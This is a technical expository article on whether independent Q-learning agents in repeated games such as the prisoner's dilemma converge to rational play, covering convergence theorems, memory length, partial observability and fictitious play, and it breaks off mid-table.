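# Do independent learners in repeated games converge to rational play?

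## Independent learners, repeated games, and what counts as rational play

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Q-learning, one of the best-studied methods, keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation, and corrects an estimate whenever a new reward comes in. The classical theory covers a single agent in an environment that follows fixed rules. In many practical settings, such as automated pricing, several agents learn at the same time. The simplest way to handle this is to give each agent a single-agent algorithm and let it treat the others as part of its environment. Such an agent is called an independent learner. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) describes the learning processes as independent in that only the shared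 environment links them.

Suppose two Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In every round, each cooperates or defects, receives a payoff that depends on both choices, and updates its Q-table. Neither table contains a model of the other player, so neither accounts for the other's learning. Whether they end up playing rationally depends on what each learner remembers from earlier rounds, how it explores, and what "rationally" means.

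### The game and its equilibria

A stage game is a single round: a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a repeated game the same players play the same stage game again and again. The prisoner's dilemma gives a player these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 3.5 | P = 1 |

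The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating. This holds here, since 2R = 6 and T + S = 3.5. Later prisoner's dilemma examples use these four payoffs unless stated otherwise.

Players of a repeated game have to weigh present payoffs against later ones. They can do this with a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, by multiplying the next round's payoff by γ, the following round's by γ², and so on. At γ = 0, only the current round counts. One can also read γ as the probability the agent assigns to the game continuing for another round. A constant payoff of x per round has a total discounted value of x/(1 − γ), so 3 per round at γ = 0.9 is worth 30.

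A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, where the state is whatever the player observes before choosing. A player without memory has only one state. If two players have two actions each, a player that remembers the previous round has four states, one for each combination of actions, and 16 policies that choose one action with certainty in each state. A stationary policy keeps its probabilities fixed over time. A best response is a policy that earns at least as much as any alternative, given the other players' policies. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) requires this to hold from every starting state, which matters when play rarely visits some of them. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the others' policies.

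The stage game has one Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect and earn 1 each, although both would earn 3 by cooperating. Defecting earns 3.5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Repetition without a known last round adds equilibria. For example, both players can follow a policy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. If neither defects, each earns 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects first earns 3.5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3.5 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperating is at least as good whenever γ ≥ 0.2. (With the common textbook value T = 5, the threshold would be 0.5.) Permanent defection remains an equilibrium at any γ. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, conclude that it matters which equilibrium learners reach, as well as whether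 they reach one.

### How a Q-learner learns

After each round a Q-learner changes one entry of its table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here s is the state the learner was in, a the action it took, r the payoff it received and s′ the state that followed. The Q-value Q(s,a) estimates the long-run discounted reward from taking a in s and choosing well afterwards. The first two terms in the brackets are the payoff just received and the discounted value of the best-rated action in the next state. Subtracting the old estimate from their sum gives the error, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error the learner corrects in each update. The learner does not update the values of actions it did not take.

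Suppose a learner without memory has γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and both Q-values at 10, and it cooperates. If the other player also cooperates, the update target is 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 and the value of cooperating rises to 10.2. If the other player defects, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the value falls to 9.9. The other player's behaviour affects the learner's Q-values only through these updates.

A learner that always takes the action it rates highest might never discover that it has underrated another one. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the learner takes its highest-rated action with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε. In a game with two actions, it therefore takes the lower-rated action with probability ε/2. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) uses this convention. Bertrand and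 colleagues define ε as the probability of taking the lower-rated action, so at ε = 0.1 their learners take that action twice as often.

Permanent exploration also changes what a learner can achieve, because the learner's policy is always slightly random. The max in the update, however, values the next state as if the learner would choose perfectly from then on. Martucci and colleagues therefore define best responses and equilibria among epsilon-greedy policies, and note that a best response among these may differ from an unrestricted one.

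### Why the single-agent guarantees lapse

Theorists usually model a single learner's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges to the correct values in such a process. The proof assumes that these probabilities stay the same over time.

Another learner breaks this condition. Suppose the other player cooperates in 95% of rounds. Defecting then earns 3.375 on average and cooperating earns 2.85. If the other player's table changes so that it cooperates in only 5% of rounds, these averages fall to 1.125 and 0.15. When players remember the previous round, even the ranking of actions can change, because cooperation may be the best response to a player who punishes defection but is never the best response to one who always defects. The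 learner averages over payoffs from both periods. The other player's policy also changes partly because of the learner's own actions.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, cites a 2003 grid game by Hu and Wellman in which independent Q-learning converged in 20% of trials. Hu and Wellman's own algorithm, Nash-Q, converged in all of them, but it requires each learner to observe the others' rewards and compute an equilibrium at every step. Goll and colleagues point out that even without a convergence guarantee, independent learners can earn rewards comparable with those of far more elaborate methods, which is one reason people keep using them. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that single-agent algorithms suffice if the opponents do not learn.

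### Fictitious opponents

That last point suggests analysing the harder case by replacing the real opponent, which changes, with an imagined one that does not, and then applying the single-agent theory. This fictitious opponent is a stationary policy that, if the real opponent followed it, would give the learner the rewards and transitions reflected in the learner's estimates. "Fictitious opponent" is not an established term, but it resembles "fictitious play", the rule of best responding to the average of an opponent's past actions as if that average were a fixed policy. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022) call this assumption of a fixed policy erroneous in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*. Unlike a player who uses fictitious play, a Q-learner holds no belief about the opponent, and the fictitious opponent exists only in the analysis.

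Meylahn and Schäfer apply the idea first to an idealised learner, which at each moment moves towards the best response to the rival's current policy, as if that policy were fixed and the environment stationary. They also use it in a proof about real Q-learners. Because both players explore, any finite sequence of actions has some chance of occurring, including a long run of rounds in which the rival appears to follow some policy π. If the learning rate is small enough, the learner can end such a run playing the best response to π, even if the rival never adopted π.

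Anyone who uses a fictitious opponent has to establish whether such an opponent exists and whether a best response to it is also a best response to the real one.

There may be no stationary opponent that explains a learner's Q-values, because the learner updates only the value of the action it takes. Suppose γ = 0, so that a Q-value estimates a one-round payoff, and a learner without memory values cooperation at 2.4 and defection at 1.5. The first value fits an opponent that cooperates 80% of the time, and the second fits one that cooperates 20% of the time. No single stationary opponent produces both. The learner formed the two estimates in different periods of the opponent's behaviour, and it now prefers cooperation although defection pays more against every stationary opponent it could be facing.

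The answer to the second question can be no even when the answer to the first is yes. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous action, and the learner, again without memory, cooperates at random in 95% of rounds. Tit-for-tat then also cooperates in 95% of rounds, whatever the learner does in the current one. Each of the learner's actions therefore earns exactly the same average payoff as it would against a fictitious opponent that cooperates at random 95% of the time. The best response to the fictitious opponent is to defect, which earns 3.375 a round. Against tit-for-tat, permanent defection earns 3.5 once and 1 in every later round, and at γ = 0.9 the best response is to keep cooperating, which earns 3 a round. The average payoffs are correct, but they leave out that defecting in one round lowers the payoff in the next.

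### Three senses of rational play

In *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, Bowling and Veloso (2001) proposed two properties that a learning agent should have when other agents are also learning. In Rawat's restatement, an algorithm is rational if it converges to a best response whenever all other players converge to stationary policies. It is convergent if it settles on a stationary policy when all players use it. We call the first criterion stationary-opponent rationality because "rational" alone is too broad.

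If every player's algorithm is both rational and convergent, play ends at a Nash equilibrium, because each player settles and so eventually faces stationary opponents and learns a best response to them. Bowling and Veloso found that existing algorithms did not meet both criteria. Rawat classifies independent Q-learning as rational but not convergent, and minimax-Q as convergent but not rational. Minimax-Q is an algorithm for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and it keeps to its cautious equilibrium policy even against an opponent it could exploit. The *AWESOME* algorithm aims at both properties in repeated games. It adapts while the other players appear stationary and otherwise retreats to an equilibrium computed in advance, which requires knowledge of the game that an independent learner lacks. Rationality in this sense guarantees a best response only against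 stationary opponents, so two Q-learners can both be rational and still never settle, since each keeps changing in response to the other.

Players are rational in the equilibrium sense when their policies together form a Nash equilibrium, but one has to specify whether that is an equilibrium of the stage game or of the repeated game. Two prisoner's dilemma players who always defect are in equilibrium in both games, and they earn a third of what they could. According to *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), several empirical studies find that learning agents frequently end up not cooperating. Two players who cooperate in every round are never in equilibrium in the stage game. They are in equilibrium in the repeated game only if their policies would make defection unprofitable, which one cannot tell from their actions alone. Learners without memory cannot punish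 defection because they cannot condition on the past, so any cooperation between them is not an equilibrium. Bertrand and colleagues object on this ground to earlier theoretical accounts of cooperation between such learners.

If learners never stop exploring, chance can push them out of any equilibrium. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure the share of time the learners spend in each pair of policies instead of asking whether play converges.

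Learning-rule rationality concerns the choice of the algorithm itself. A rule may lead to equilibrium whenever all players use it, and yet one player might gain by switching to a different rule. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) notes that this question has received relatively little attention. In 2002 Brafman and Tennenholtz gave the name learning equilibrium to the case in which nobody gains by switching. Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, turned the idea into a measure, the rationality ratio:

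$$\frac{U_1(A',A)}{U_1(A,A)}$$

A learning rule A is c-rational if, in every game where both players use it, player 1 cannot raise their long-run average payoff by more than a factor of c by switching to another rule A′. With c = 1, switching never raises player 1's payoff. Fictitious play is not c-rational for any c, so abandoning it can multiply a player's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor. Bajaj and colleagues fix this by modifying the rule so that a player follows fictitious play until the other player departs from it, then keeps that player's payoff as low as possible. This threat works because each player sees the other's actions and payoffs. Independent learners see only their own rewards, and without the other player's actions and payoffs, there are games in which no rule is c-rational for any c.

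A designer who picks a learning rate or an exploration rate for Q-learning is also making a strategic choice. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) treats that choice as a game between designers whose learners pick routes through a network. Some learning rates would be best for the group as a whole, but the analysis found no single setting that all designers could use without any of them gaining by switching to another.

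The result of such a game can also depend on which payoffs one counts. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) studies two Q-learning sellers that compete on price. The equilibrium learning rate was 0.22 whether every round of learning counted or only the final policies did, but the equilibrium discount factor and exploration rate were very different in the two cases. The discount factor was 0.99 when only the final policies counted. Most of the literature evaluates the final policies. The paper argues that this makes sense only if the algorithms train together and then stop learning, and if their designers do not care what they earn during training. It also argues that designers who arrange all this are already colluding.

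## An opponent that never changes its policy

An independent learner's task is easiest when its opponent follows the same policy in every round, because the fictitious opponent it learns to play against can then match the real one. They match if the learner observes everything the opponent's choices depend on. The learner then faces an ordinary MDP, and Q-learning finds a best response. If the learner misses some of this information, it may still converge, but to a best response against an average of the opponent's behaviour, and that average depends on how the learner itself plays.

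### The exact reduction

Let s be the state the learner observes before a round, a its own action and b the opponent's. Suppose the opponent chooses b with a probability σ(b | s) that depends on nothing except s. Averaging over the opponent's actions gives the learner an expected payoff and a set of transition probabilities:

$$\bar r(s,a)=\sum_b \sigma(b\mid s)\,u(a,b), \qquad \bar P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \sigma(b\mid s)\,\mathbf 1\{s'=f(s,a,b)\}$$

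u(a,b) is the learner's payoff, and f is the rule that turns the old state and the two actions into the new state. For a learner that remembers only the last round, f(s,a,b) is the pair (a,b). The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Neither r̄ nor P̄ changes over time or depends on anything that happened before s, so together they define an MDP. An optimal policy in this MDP is a best response to σ, and at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

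Suppose an opponent always cooperates after the learner cooperates, and cooperates with probability 1/4 after the learner defects. In a round that follows a defection by the learner, cooperating earns the learner 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 on average, and defecting earns 0.25 × 3.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.625. The learner doesn't need to be given the probability of 1/4, since its average payoffs already reflect it. At a discount factor of 0.9, its best response is still to cooperate in every state, until the opponent's probability of cooperating after a defection reaches about 77%.

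### When Q-learning finds the best response

Watkins and Dayan's theorem applies directly to this MDP. It concerns a finite set of states and actions, bounded payoffs and a discount factor below 1. Write α₁, α₂ and so on for the learning rates that the learner uses in successive updates of one entry of its table. If the learner updates every entry infinitely often, and if for every entry

$$\sum_n \alpha_n=\infty, \qquad \sum_n \alpha_n^2<\infty,$$

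then with probability 1 its Q-values converge to the unique solution of

$$Q^*(s,a)=\bar r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{b}Q^*(s',b),$$

where b now runs over the learner's own actions. The solution is unique because the right-hand side is a contraction. If two tables differ by at most x in any entry, then putting both through the right-hand side gives tables that differ by at most γx. Repeated updates therefore shrink any systematic error, while the conditions on the learning rates deal with chance.

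The sum of the learning rates has to be infinite so that the effect of the starting values can fade to zero. With rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the starting value would keep about 29% of the weight forever. The sum of the squared rates has to be finite so that the noise from a randomising opponent averages out. A rate of 1/n satisfies both conditions. A constant rate of 0.1 fails the second, so the Q-values keep fluctuating around the correct ones when the opponent randomises. If the opponent never randomises, there is no noise, and a constant rate works too.

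Exploration is the more demanding condition. For discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, the equation for Q* has exactly one solution whatever the structure of the MDP, so the remaining assumptions concern how the learner explores (*A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, 2025). The standard proof restricts the learner's behaviour only by requiring it to keep returning to every state and trying every action there, so the learner can change its policy any number of times while it learns (Kara and Yüksel, *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, 2024).

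The opponent may prevent the learner from updating every Q-value infinitely often. For example, if the opponent cooperates until the learner defects and then defects forever, a single exploratory defection means the learner never again sees a state in which cooperation is intact. It would have to restart the game many times to learn what cooperation is worth. Against opponents that do let the learner return to every state, Q-learning meets Bowling and Veloso's rationality criterion. If exploration fades slowly enough that every Q-value is still updated infinitely often, the learner's actual play also approaches a best response.

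### Tit-for-tat

Against tit-for-tat, a learner needs to observe only its own last move. If it cooperated, the opponent will cooperate this round, so cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 3.5. If it defected, the opponent will defect this round, so cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1.

For a learner that has been cooperating, the choice between continuing and defecting forever is the same as against a player who never forgives, so cooperating is better when γ is above 0.2. A learner that has just defected loses 1 in the current round by returning to cooperation and gains 2 in every later round, so returning is better when 2γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 1, which means γ is above 1/3. The best response is therefore to always defect when γ is below 0.2, to repeat one's own last move when γ is between 0.2 and 1/3, and to always cooperate when γ is above 1/3. Alternating between the two actions earns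 3.5 and 0 in turn and is not a best response at any γ.

At γ = 0.9, Q-learning converges to these values:

| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| After cooperating | 30 | 27.8 |
| After defecting | 27 | 25.3 |

One bit of memory is enough to correct the mistake that a learner without memory makes against tit-for-tat.

A learner that explores too little can still miss the best response. Suppose all Q-values start at 0 and the learner defects in its first two rounds. The value of defecting after a defection is now positive, while the value of cooperating there is still 0. A learner that never explores will then defect forever, earning 1 a round, and its estimate for defection will converge to 10, the correct value of permanent defection. Its estimate for cooperation should be higher but stays at 0 because the learner never tries it. Exploring forever also reduces earnings. A learner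 that has found the right policy but still defects at random in 5% of rounds earns about 2.88 a round against tit-for-tat instead of 3.

### How much memory a player needs

Tit-for-tat depends only on the previous round. If the opponent's policy depends on the last k rounds, a learner that remembers k rounds is again in an MDP, with more states. William Press and Freeman Dyson proved in 2012 that the learner cannot do better by remembering more rounds than the opponent does, at least in a game between two players.

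Let X be the player with the shorter memory and Y the player with the longer one. Before each round X observes a recent history h, while Y observes h and also some older history g. If Y plays b with probability σ(b | h, g), we can define a shorter-memory policy by averaging over g:

$$\bar\sigma(b\mid h)=\sum_g \Pr(g\mid h)\,\sigma(b\mid h,g)$$

When these two players play each other, the weight Pr(g | h) is the long-run share of occurrences of h that came after g. X does not react to g, so once we know h, X's action carries no information about g. X's and Y's actions are therefore still independent given h after we average over g, and the pair of actions that follows h has the same probabilities whether Y uses σ or σ̄. The long-run frequencies of all outcomes are then the same, and so are both players' average scores.

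Against a single opponent with a fixed policy, a player can earn as much with the opponent's memory length as with a longer one. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, use this to compute best responses to opponents that remember k rounds and give every action some probability in every state. They treat the opponent as a Markov decision process and prove that at least one best response is deterministic. In the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that remembers one round, a player's average score moves in only one direction as one of its cooperation probabilities increases and the others stay fixed. Checking the deterministic policies, which give eleven distinct scores, is therefore enough to find a best response.

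A best response does not always give the player a good outcome. In one of Wang and Lin's examples, with T = 5 and the other payoffs unchanged, the opponent cooperates with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.5 after being defected on, 0.2 after defecting on a cooperator, and 0.1 after mutual defection. The best response is to always cooperate, which earns the player 2 a round and the opponent 3.67. A Q-learner with enough patience would find this policy and be fully rational in the stationary-opponent sense.

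Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that if an opponent reacts only to the learner's last n actions, the learner has a deterministic best response that depends only on those same n actions. The learner can therefore ignore the opponent's past moves, as it can against tit-for-tat. This leaves 16 policies to check for n = 2 and at most 256 for n = 3.

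Wang and Lin show that a player facing several opponents in a tournament, rather than one, may have no deterministic best response. Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, found that longer memory helps in this setting. They drew 152 random pairs of opponents that remember one round, and optimised two kinds of player against each pair. One kind remembered one round, and the other also took account of the opponent's first two moves. The second kind always did at least as well and often better, likely because the opening moves help it tell the two opponents apart, which a single one-round policy cannot do.

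Press and Dyson's result also lets us replace an opponent that has a longer memory than the learner with σ̄, without changing anyone's score. But the weights Pr(g | h) depend on both players' policies. When the learner changes its policy, the older histories behind a given h change in frequency, so σ̄ generally changes too. Finding a best response requires comparing the learner's policies against a single opponent that is valid for all of them, and σ̄ is generally valid only for the policy it was computed from.

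### Q-learning on an incomplete state

A Q-learner that remembers less than its opponent updates its table as if its state were complete. For a long time there was little theory about where this leads. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in 1994 that Q-learning can converge when it treats partial observations as states, but did not analyse what the limit means. Several newer theorems identify this limit.

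Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, consider an environment whose next observation may depend on the entire past. The learner compresses that past into a finite state s and plays a fixed randomised policy φ(a | s) while it learns. The environment and the learner together have to form a stationary and ergodic process, which means that the statistics do not drift and that long-run frequencies come out the same in every run. Every pair of state and action must occur with positive probability, and the learning rates must satisfy the two conditions above. Then the Q-values converge with probability 1 to the solution of

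$$Q^*(s,a)=\bar r_\varphi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P_\varphi(s'\mid s,a)\max_b Q^*(s',b)$$

This is the equation of an ordinary MDP whose payoffs and transitions are averaged over whatever the learner does not see, weighted by how often each hidden circumstance occurs while the learner plays φ. In a repeated game, these are the payoffs and transitions the learner would face against Press and Dyson's σ̄ for φ. This fictitious opponent exists here, and the learner's table converges to the values of best responding to it.

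The proof splits each update into three parts: the update that the averaged MDP would produce, random noise, and an offset. The offset arises because the hidden history makes the true probabilities in any given round differ from the averaged ones. For any fixed table of Q-values, the offset averages to zero under the stationary distribution, so it cancels over many small updates. However, Chandak and colleagues could not obtain a good bound on the offset's effect after a finite number of rounds, a difficulty they call the curse of non-Markovianity.

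Kara and Yüksel reach the same kind of limit under weaker assumptions on the environment. The process need not be stationary from the start, as long as its long-run averages settle, but the learning rate must be 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of visits to the entry. They also give an example in which the limit is not optimal. A machine breaks down because of a disturbance that tends to persist. The learner observes only whether the machine works, and explores by flipping a coin to decide whether to repair it. Q-learning converges to a policy of repairing the machine whenever it is broken, at a discounted cost of about 1.66. A learner that also remembers whether the machine was working one step earlier learns to repair it only if it was already broken then, at a cost of about 1.59.

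Two papers from 2026 extend the theory. Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, calls the averaged problem the stationary regime MDP and moves from tables to linear function approximation, in which the learner estimates values as weighted sums of features. Estimating the value of a fixed policy still converges, to the answer the same method would give in the stationary regime MDP. Q-learning generally does not converge, with exceptions such as when each feature marks one cell of a grid over the states and actions, which makes the method a table again. Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Adaptive Agent Design*, prove convergence for soft Q-learning, which replaces the max in the update with a smoothed version and learns a policy that favours better actions without ruling out worse ones. They state that their theorem concerns the averaged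 process and does not by itself show that the learned policy is nearly optimal in the real environment.

All of these convergence results for Q-learning assume that the learner's behaviour stays fixed during learning, which is why Chandak and colleagues describe their scheme as off-line. An epsilon-greedy learner violates this assumption because its behaviour changes with its Q-values. This does no harm when the state is complete, since the correct values do not depend on behaviour. But when the state is incomplete, the values the learner is trying to estimate change with its own policy, even though the opponent never changes.

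### An opponent that tolerates one defection

Tit-for-two-tats, an opponent that defects only after two defections in a row, shows what can go wrong. A learner that remembers only the last round could easily carry out the best response, which is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. The opponent then never sees two defections in a row, so it always cooperates, and the learner earns 3.5 and 3 in alternate rounds. Glynatsi and colleagues use the same alternation to test whether a policy can sustain cooperation, and tit-for-two-tats fails.

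In most states, the learner's view is enough to predict the opponent's next move. If the learner has just cooperated, the opponent will cooperate. If both have just defected, the opponent will defect again, because it would have defected only if the learner had already defected in the two rounds before. The state is ambiguous only when the learner has just defected and the opponent has cooperated. The opponent will then cooperate again if the learner cooperated in the round before that, and defect if the learner defected in that round too.

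Suppose the learner explores by defecting with probability p in every round, whatever the state. An unpunished defection comes after a cooperation with probability proportional to 1 − p. For it to come after another defection, the learner must have cooperated one round earlier still, since otherwise the opponent would already have retaliated, and the probability is proportional to p(1 − p). The averaged opponent therefore cooperates after an unpunished defection with probability

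$$\frac{1-p}{(1-p)+p(1-p)}=\frac{1}{1+p}$$

With p = 1/2 this is 2/3. Take a discount factor of 0.95 and start from a round after the learner has cooperated. Cooperating always is worth 3/0.05 = 60. Alternating earns 3.5 in the first round of each pair. In the second it seems to earn only 2/3 × 3 = 2, because the averaged opponent retaliates a third of the time. Its value appears to be

$$\frac{3.5+0.95\times 2}{1-0.95^2}=\frac{5.4}{0.0975}\approx 55.4$$

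Q-learning thus converges to a policy of cooperating in every state. But the opponent never retaliates against alternation, so alternating is worth (3.5 + 0.95 × 3)/0.0975 ≈ 65.1. The learned policy is a correct best response to a different opponent from the one the learner faces. The retaliation in the learner's data followed two consecutive defections, which an alternating player never commits.

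More data would not help, because 55.4 is the exact long-run answer to the wrong problem. The learner's memory is long enough to carry out the best policy but too short to attribute the punishments to the right cause.

### Exploring around the learned policy

The error depends on how the learner explores. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) makes the general point that when the learner's state is incomplete, the limiting Q-values and the policy derived from them depend on the policy used during learning.

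We can calculate the effect exactly here. Let d be the probability that the learner defects immediately after an unpunished defection. Every unpunished defection that follows a cooperation leads, on average, to d more that follow a defection. The averaged opponent therefore cooperates in the ambiguous state with probability 1/(1 + d), which depends on no other feature of the learner's behaviour. The table gives the apparent value of three policies at different values of d, and what each policy actually earns. Under the third policy, the learner defects in every round except after mutual defection.

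| Learner's d while exploring | Averaged opponent cooperates | Always cooperate | Alternate | Defect except after mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 60 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 60 | 62.5 | 61.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.980 | 60 | 64.6 | 67.9 |
| Real opponent | | 60 | 65.1 | 41.7 |

Suppose the learner has concluded from its coin-flip exploration that it should always cooperate, and now explores around that policy by departing from it in 10% of cases. Double defections become rare, so the averaged opponent looks more tolerant, and alternating becomes the best-rated policy at 62.5. If the learner then explores around alternation at the same 10% rate, it still cooperates 90% of the time after an unpunished defection, so d does not change and alternating remains the best-rated policy. Alternating is the true best response, and the learner's own behaviour keeps confirming it.

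Reducing the randomness further brings the error back in another form. At 2%, the averaged opponent cooperates 98% of the time after an unpunished defection, so the learner concludes that it can keep defecting. The real opponent accepts the second defection but punishes the third. The learner earns 3.5, 3.5, 1 and 0 in a repeating cycle, an average of 2 a round, which is less than it would earn by cooperating. If it explores around this new policy, d jumps to 0.98, the averaged opponent cooperates only about half the time in the ambiguous state, and always cooperating is again the best-rated policy. The switching between policies can then repeat.

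Alternation is the best-rated policy only when d lies between about 0.077 and 0.213. For an epsilon-greedy learner, which takes its lower-rated action with probability ε/2, this means an ε between about 0.15 and 0.43. Above that range, permanent cooperation produces data that favours continuing to cooperate, so the original mistake is stable. Below it, no deterministic policy is favoured by its own data, because any policy that cooperates after an unpunished defection produces data that favours defecting there, and any policy that defects there produces data that favours cooperating. A learner with ε = 0.1 therefore cannot settle on a fixed policy against this opponent, even though the opponent is stationary.

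The limitation in Press and Dyson's result explains this. When d is small and the learner alternates, the averaged opponent gives alternation a value of 64.6, close to the correct 65.1, because the weights come from nearly that policy. Its value for repeated defection is far off because that policy would produce quite different histories. Exploring close to the current policy therefore gives an accurate estimate of that policy's value but not an accurate comparison with other policies.

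### When the replacement is safe

The replacement is exact when the learner's state contains everything the opponent reacts to. Against tit-for-two-tats, the learner can meet this condition by remembering its own last two actions instead of both players' last actions, which gives four states in either case. By Glynatsi and colleagues' theorem, a learner with this memory can find a best response. It would learn to alternate under any exploration that keeps visiting all four states. In general, a learner does not know which part of the past its opponent uses. Remembering more rounds covers more opponents, but each extra round of both players' actions multiplies the number of states by four, and the learner must visit each state enough times.

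A shorter memory is sometimes sufficient even when the opponent's is longer, and Max Planck Society's *Players Can Succeed with Less Memory in Game Settings* (2025) reports conditions under which a player can remember less than its opponent and still play optimally. For the case where the state is nearly complete, Chandak and colleagues prove an error bound. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that the probabilities of the next observation given the learner's state and action differ by at most ε from the probabilities given the full history, for every possible history. (This ε is unrelated to the exploration rate.) Then the learned Q-values differ from the true optimal ones by at most

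$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

An opponent that plays tit-for-tat in 99% of rounds and consults its older memories in the other 1% has an ε of at most 0.01. At γ = 0.5, where values run from 0 to 2, the bound is 0.04 and the replacement is clearly safe. At γ = 0.95, where values run from 0 to 20, the bound is 4, which could be larger than the difference between a good policy and a bad one. Against tit-for-two-tats with coin-flip exploration, ε is 2/3 and the bound at γ = 0.95 is 267, which is uninformative because it far exceeds the maximum value of 20. Patient learners are more affected by the replacement because a small error in the predicted next round affects the value of every round after it.

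Requiring a small error for every history is a severe condition, and Kara and Yüksel consider it too restrictive for many problems with hidden states. They rely on filter stability instead. An observer who starts with the wrong belief about the hidden state should, after seeing a few rounds, end up with nearly the same belief as one who started with the right one. For a learner that remembers the last N observations and actions, the expected loss from using the learned policy is at most

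$$\frac{2\lVert c\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t L_t$$

where ‖c‖∞ is the largest cost in one round and L_t is the expected disagreement that remains after N rounds of observation, under whichever policy makes it largest. If recent play reveals the opponent's hidden state, L_t is small and falls as N grows. The maximum over policies is what makes this a guarantee for comparing policies, since an opponent that looks predictable only while the learner behaves in its usual way still has a large L_t. Where states are continuous, as prices are, and the learner groups them into bins, a similar bound grows in proportion to the width of the bins, provided that costs and transitions vary smoothly with the state.

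Velicheti and colleagues separate the loss into two parts. Smoothing the policy accounts for at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions and τ, the temperature, controls how much the policy randomises. With two actions, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, this is about 1.4, and the designer can reduce it by lowering τ. The other part comes from the compressed state and from averages taken under the exploration policy, and it has no general bound without assumptions about the environment. They therefore treat the choice of memory as a separate problem. Their algorithm trains a policy for one way of compressing the past, plays that policy in the real environment to measure what it earns, and then adjusts the compression. Against tit-for-two-tats, alternation would earn 65.1 in such a trial and permanent cooperation 60, although the learner's Q-values, computed from its exploration data,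 are higher for permanent cooperation.

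## Two learners without memory in zero-sum and common-interest games

When both players learn, neither faces a fixed policy. In some kinds of game, though, the two can reach an equilibrium even if each treats the other as fixed. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a common-interest game, also called a partnership game, both players receive the same payoff. The learners in this section have no memory, their Q-values estimate one-round payoffs, and the equilibria are those of the stage game.

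### Fictitious play

George Brown introduced fictitious play in 1951. Each player best responds to its belief about the other, which is the share of past rounds in which the other chose each action. After round k the belief changes by

$$y_{k+1}=y_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\,(b_k-y_k),$$

where b_k has a 1 for the action the opponent just chose and a 0 for every other action. Unlike a Q-learner, the player has to see the opponent's actions and know its own payoffs.

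When both players use this rule, its assumption of a fixed opponent is false, because each chooses its action based on the other's record.

In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails, and the matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the choices agree and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads half of the time. Suppose each player starts with a count of 1 for the other's heads and 0.5 for the other's tails, which avoids ties. Both then expect heads with probability 2/3, so the matcher plays heads, and the mismatcher plays tails and wins. The matcher's counts are now 1 heads and 1.5 tails, so it switches to tails. The mismatcher's counts are 2 heads and 0.5 tails, so it keeps playing tails and loses the next two rounds. It has then counted more tails than heads, and switches to heads.

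| Rounds | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Winner | Matcher's belief in heads afterwards | Mismatcher's belief in heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | tails | mismatcher | 40% | 80% |
| 2–3 | tails | tails | matcher | 22% | 44% |
| 4–6 | tails | heads | mismatcher | 53% | 27% |
| 7–10 | heads | heads | matcher | 70% | 52% |
| 11–15 | heads | tails | mismatcher | 48% | 67% |
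| 16–21 | tails | tails | matcher | 36% | 49% |

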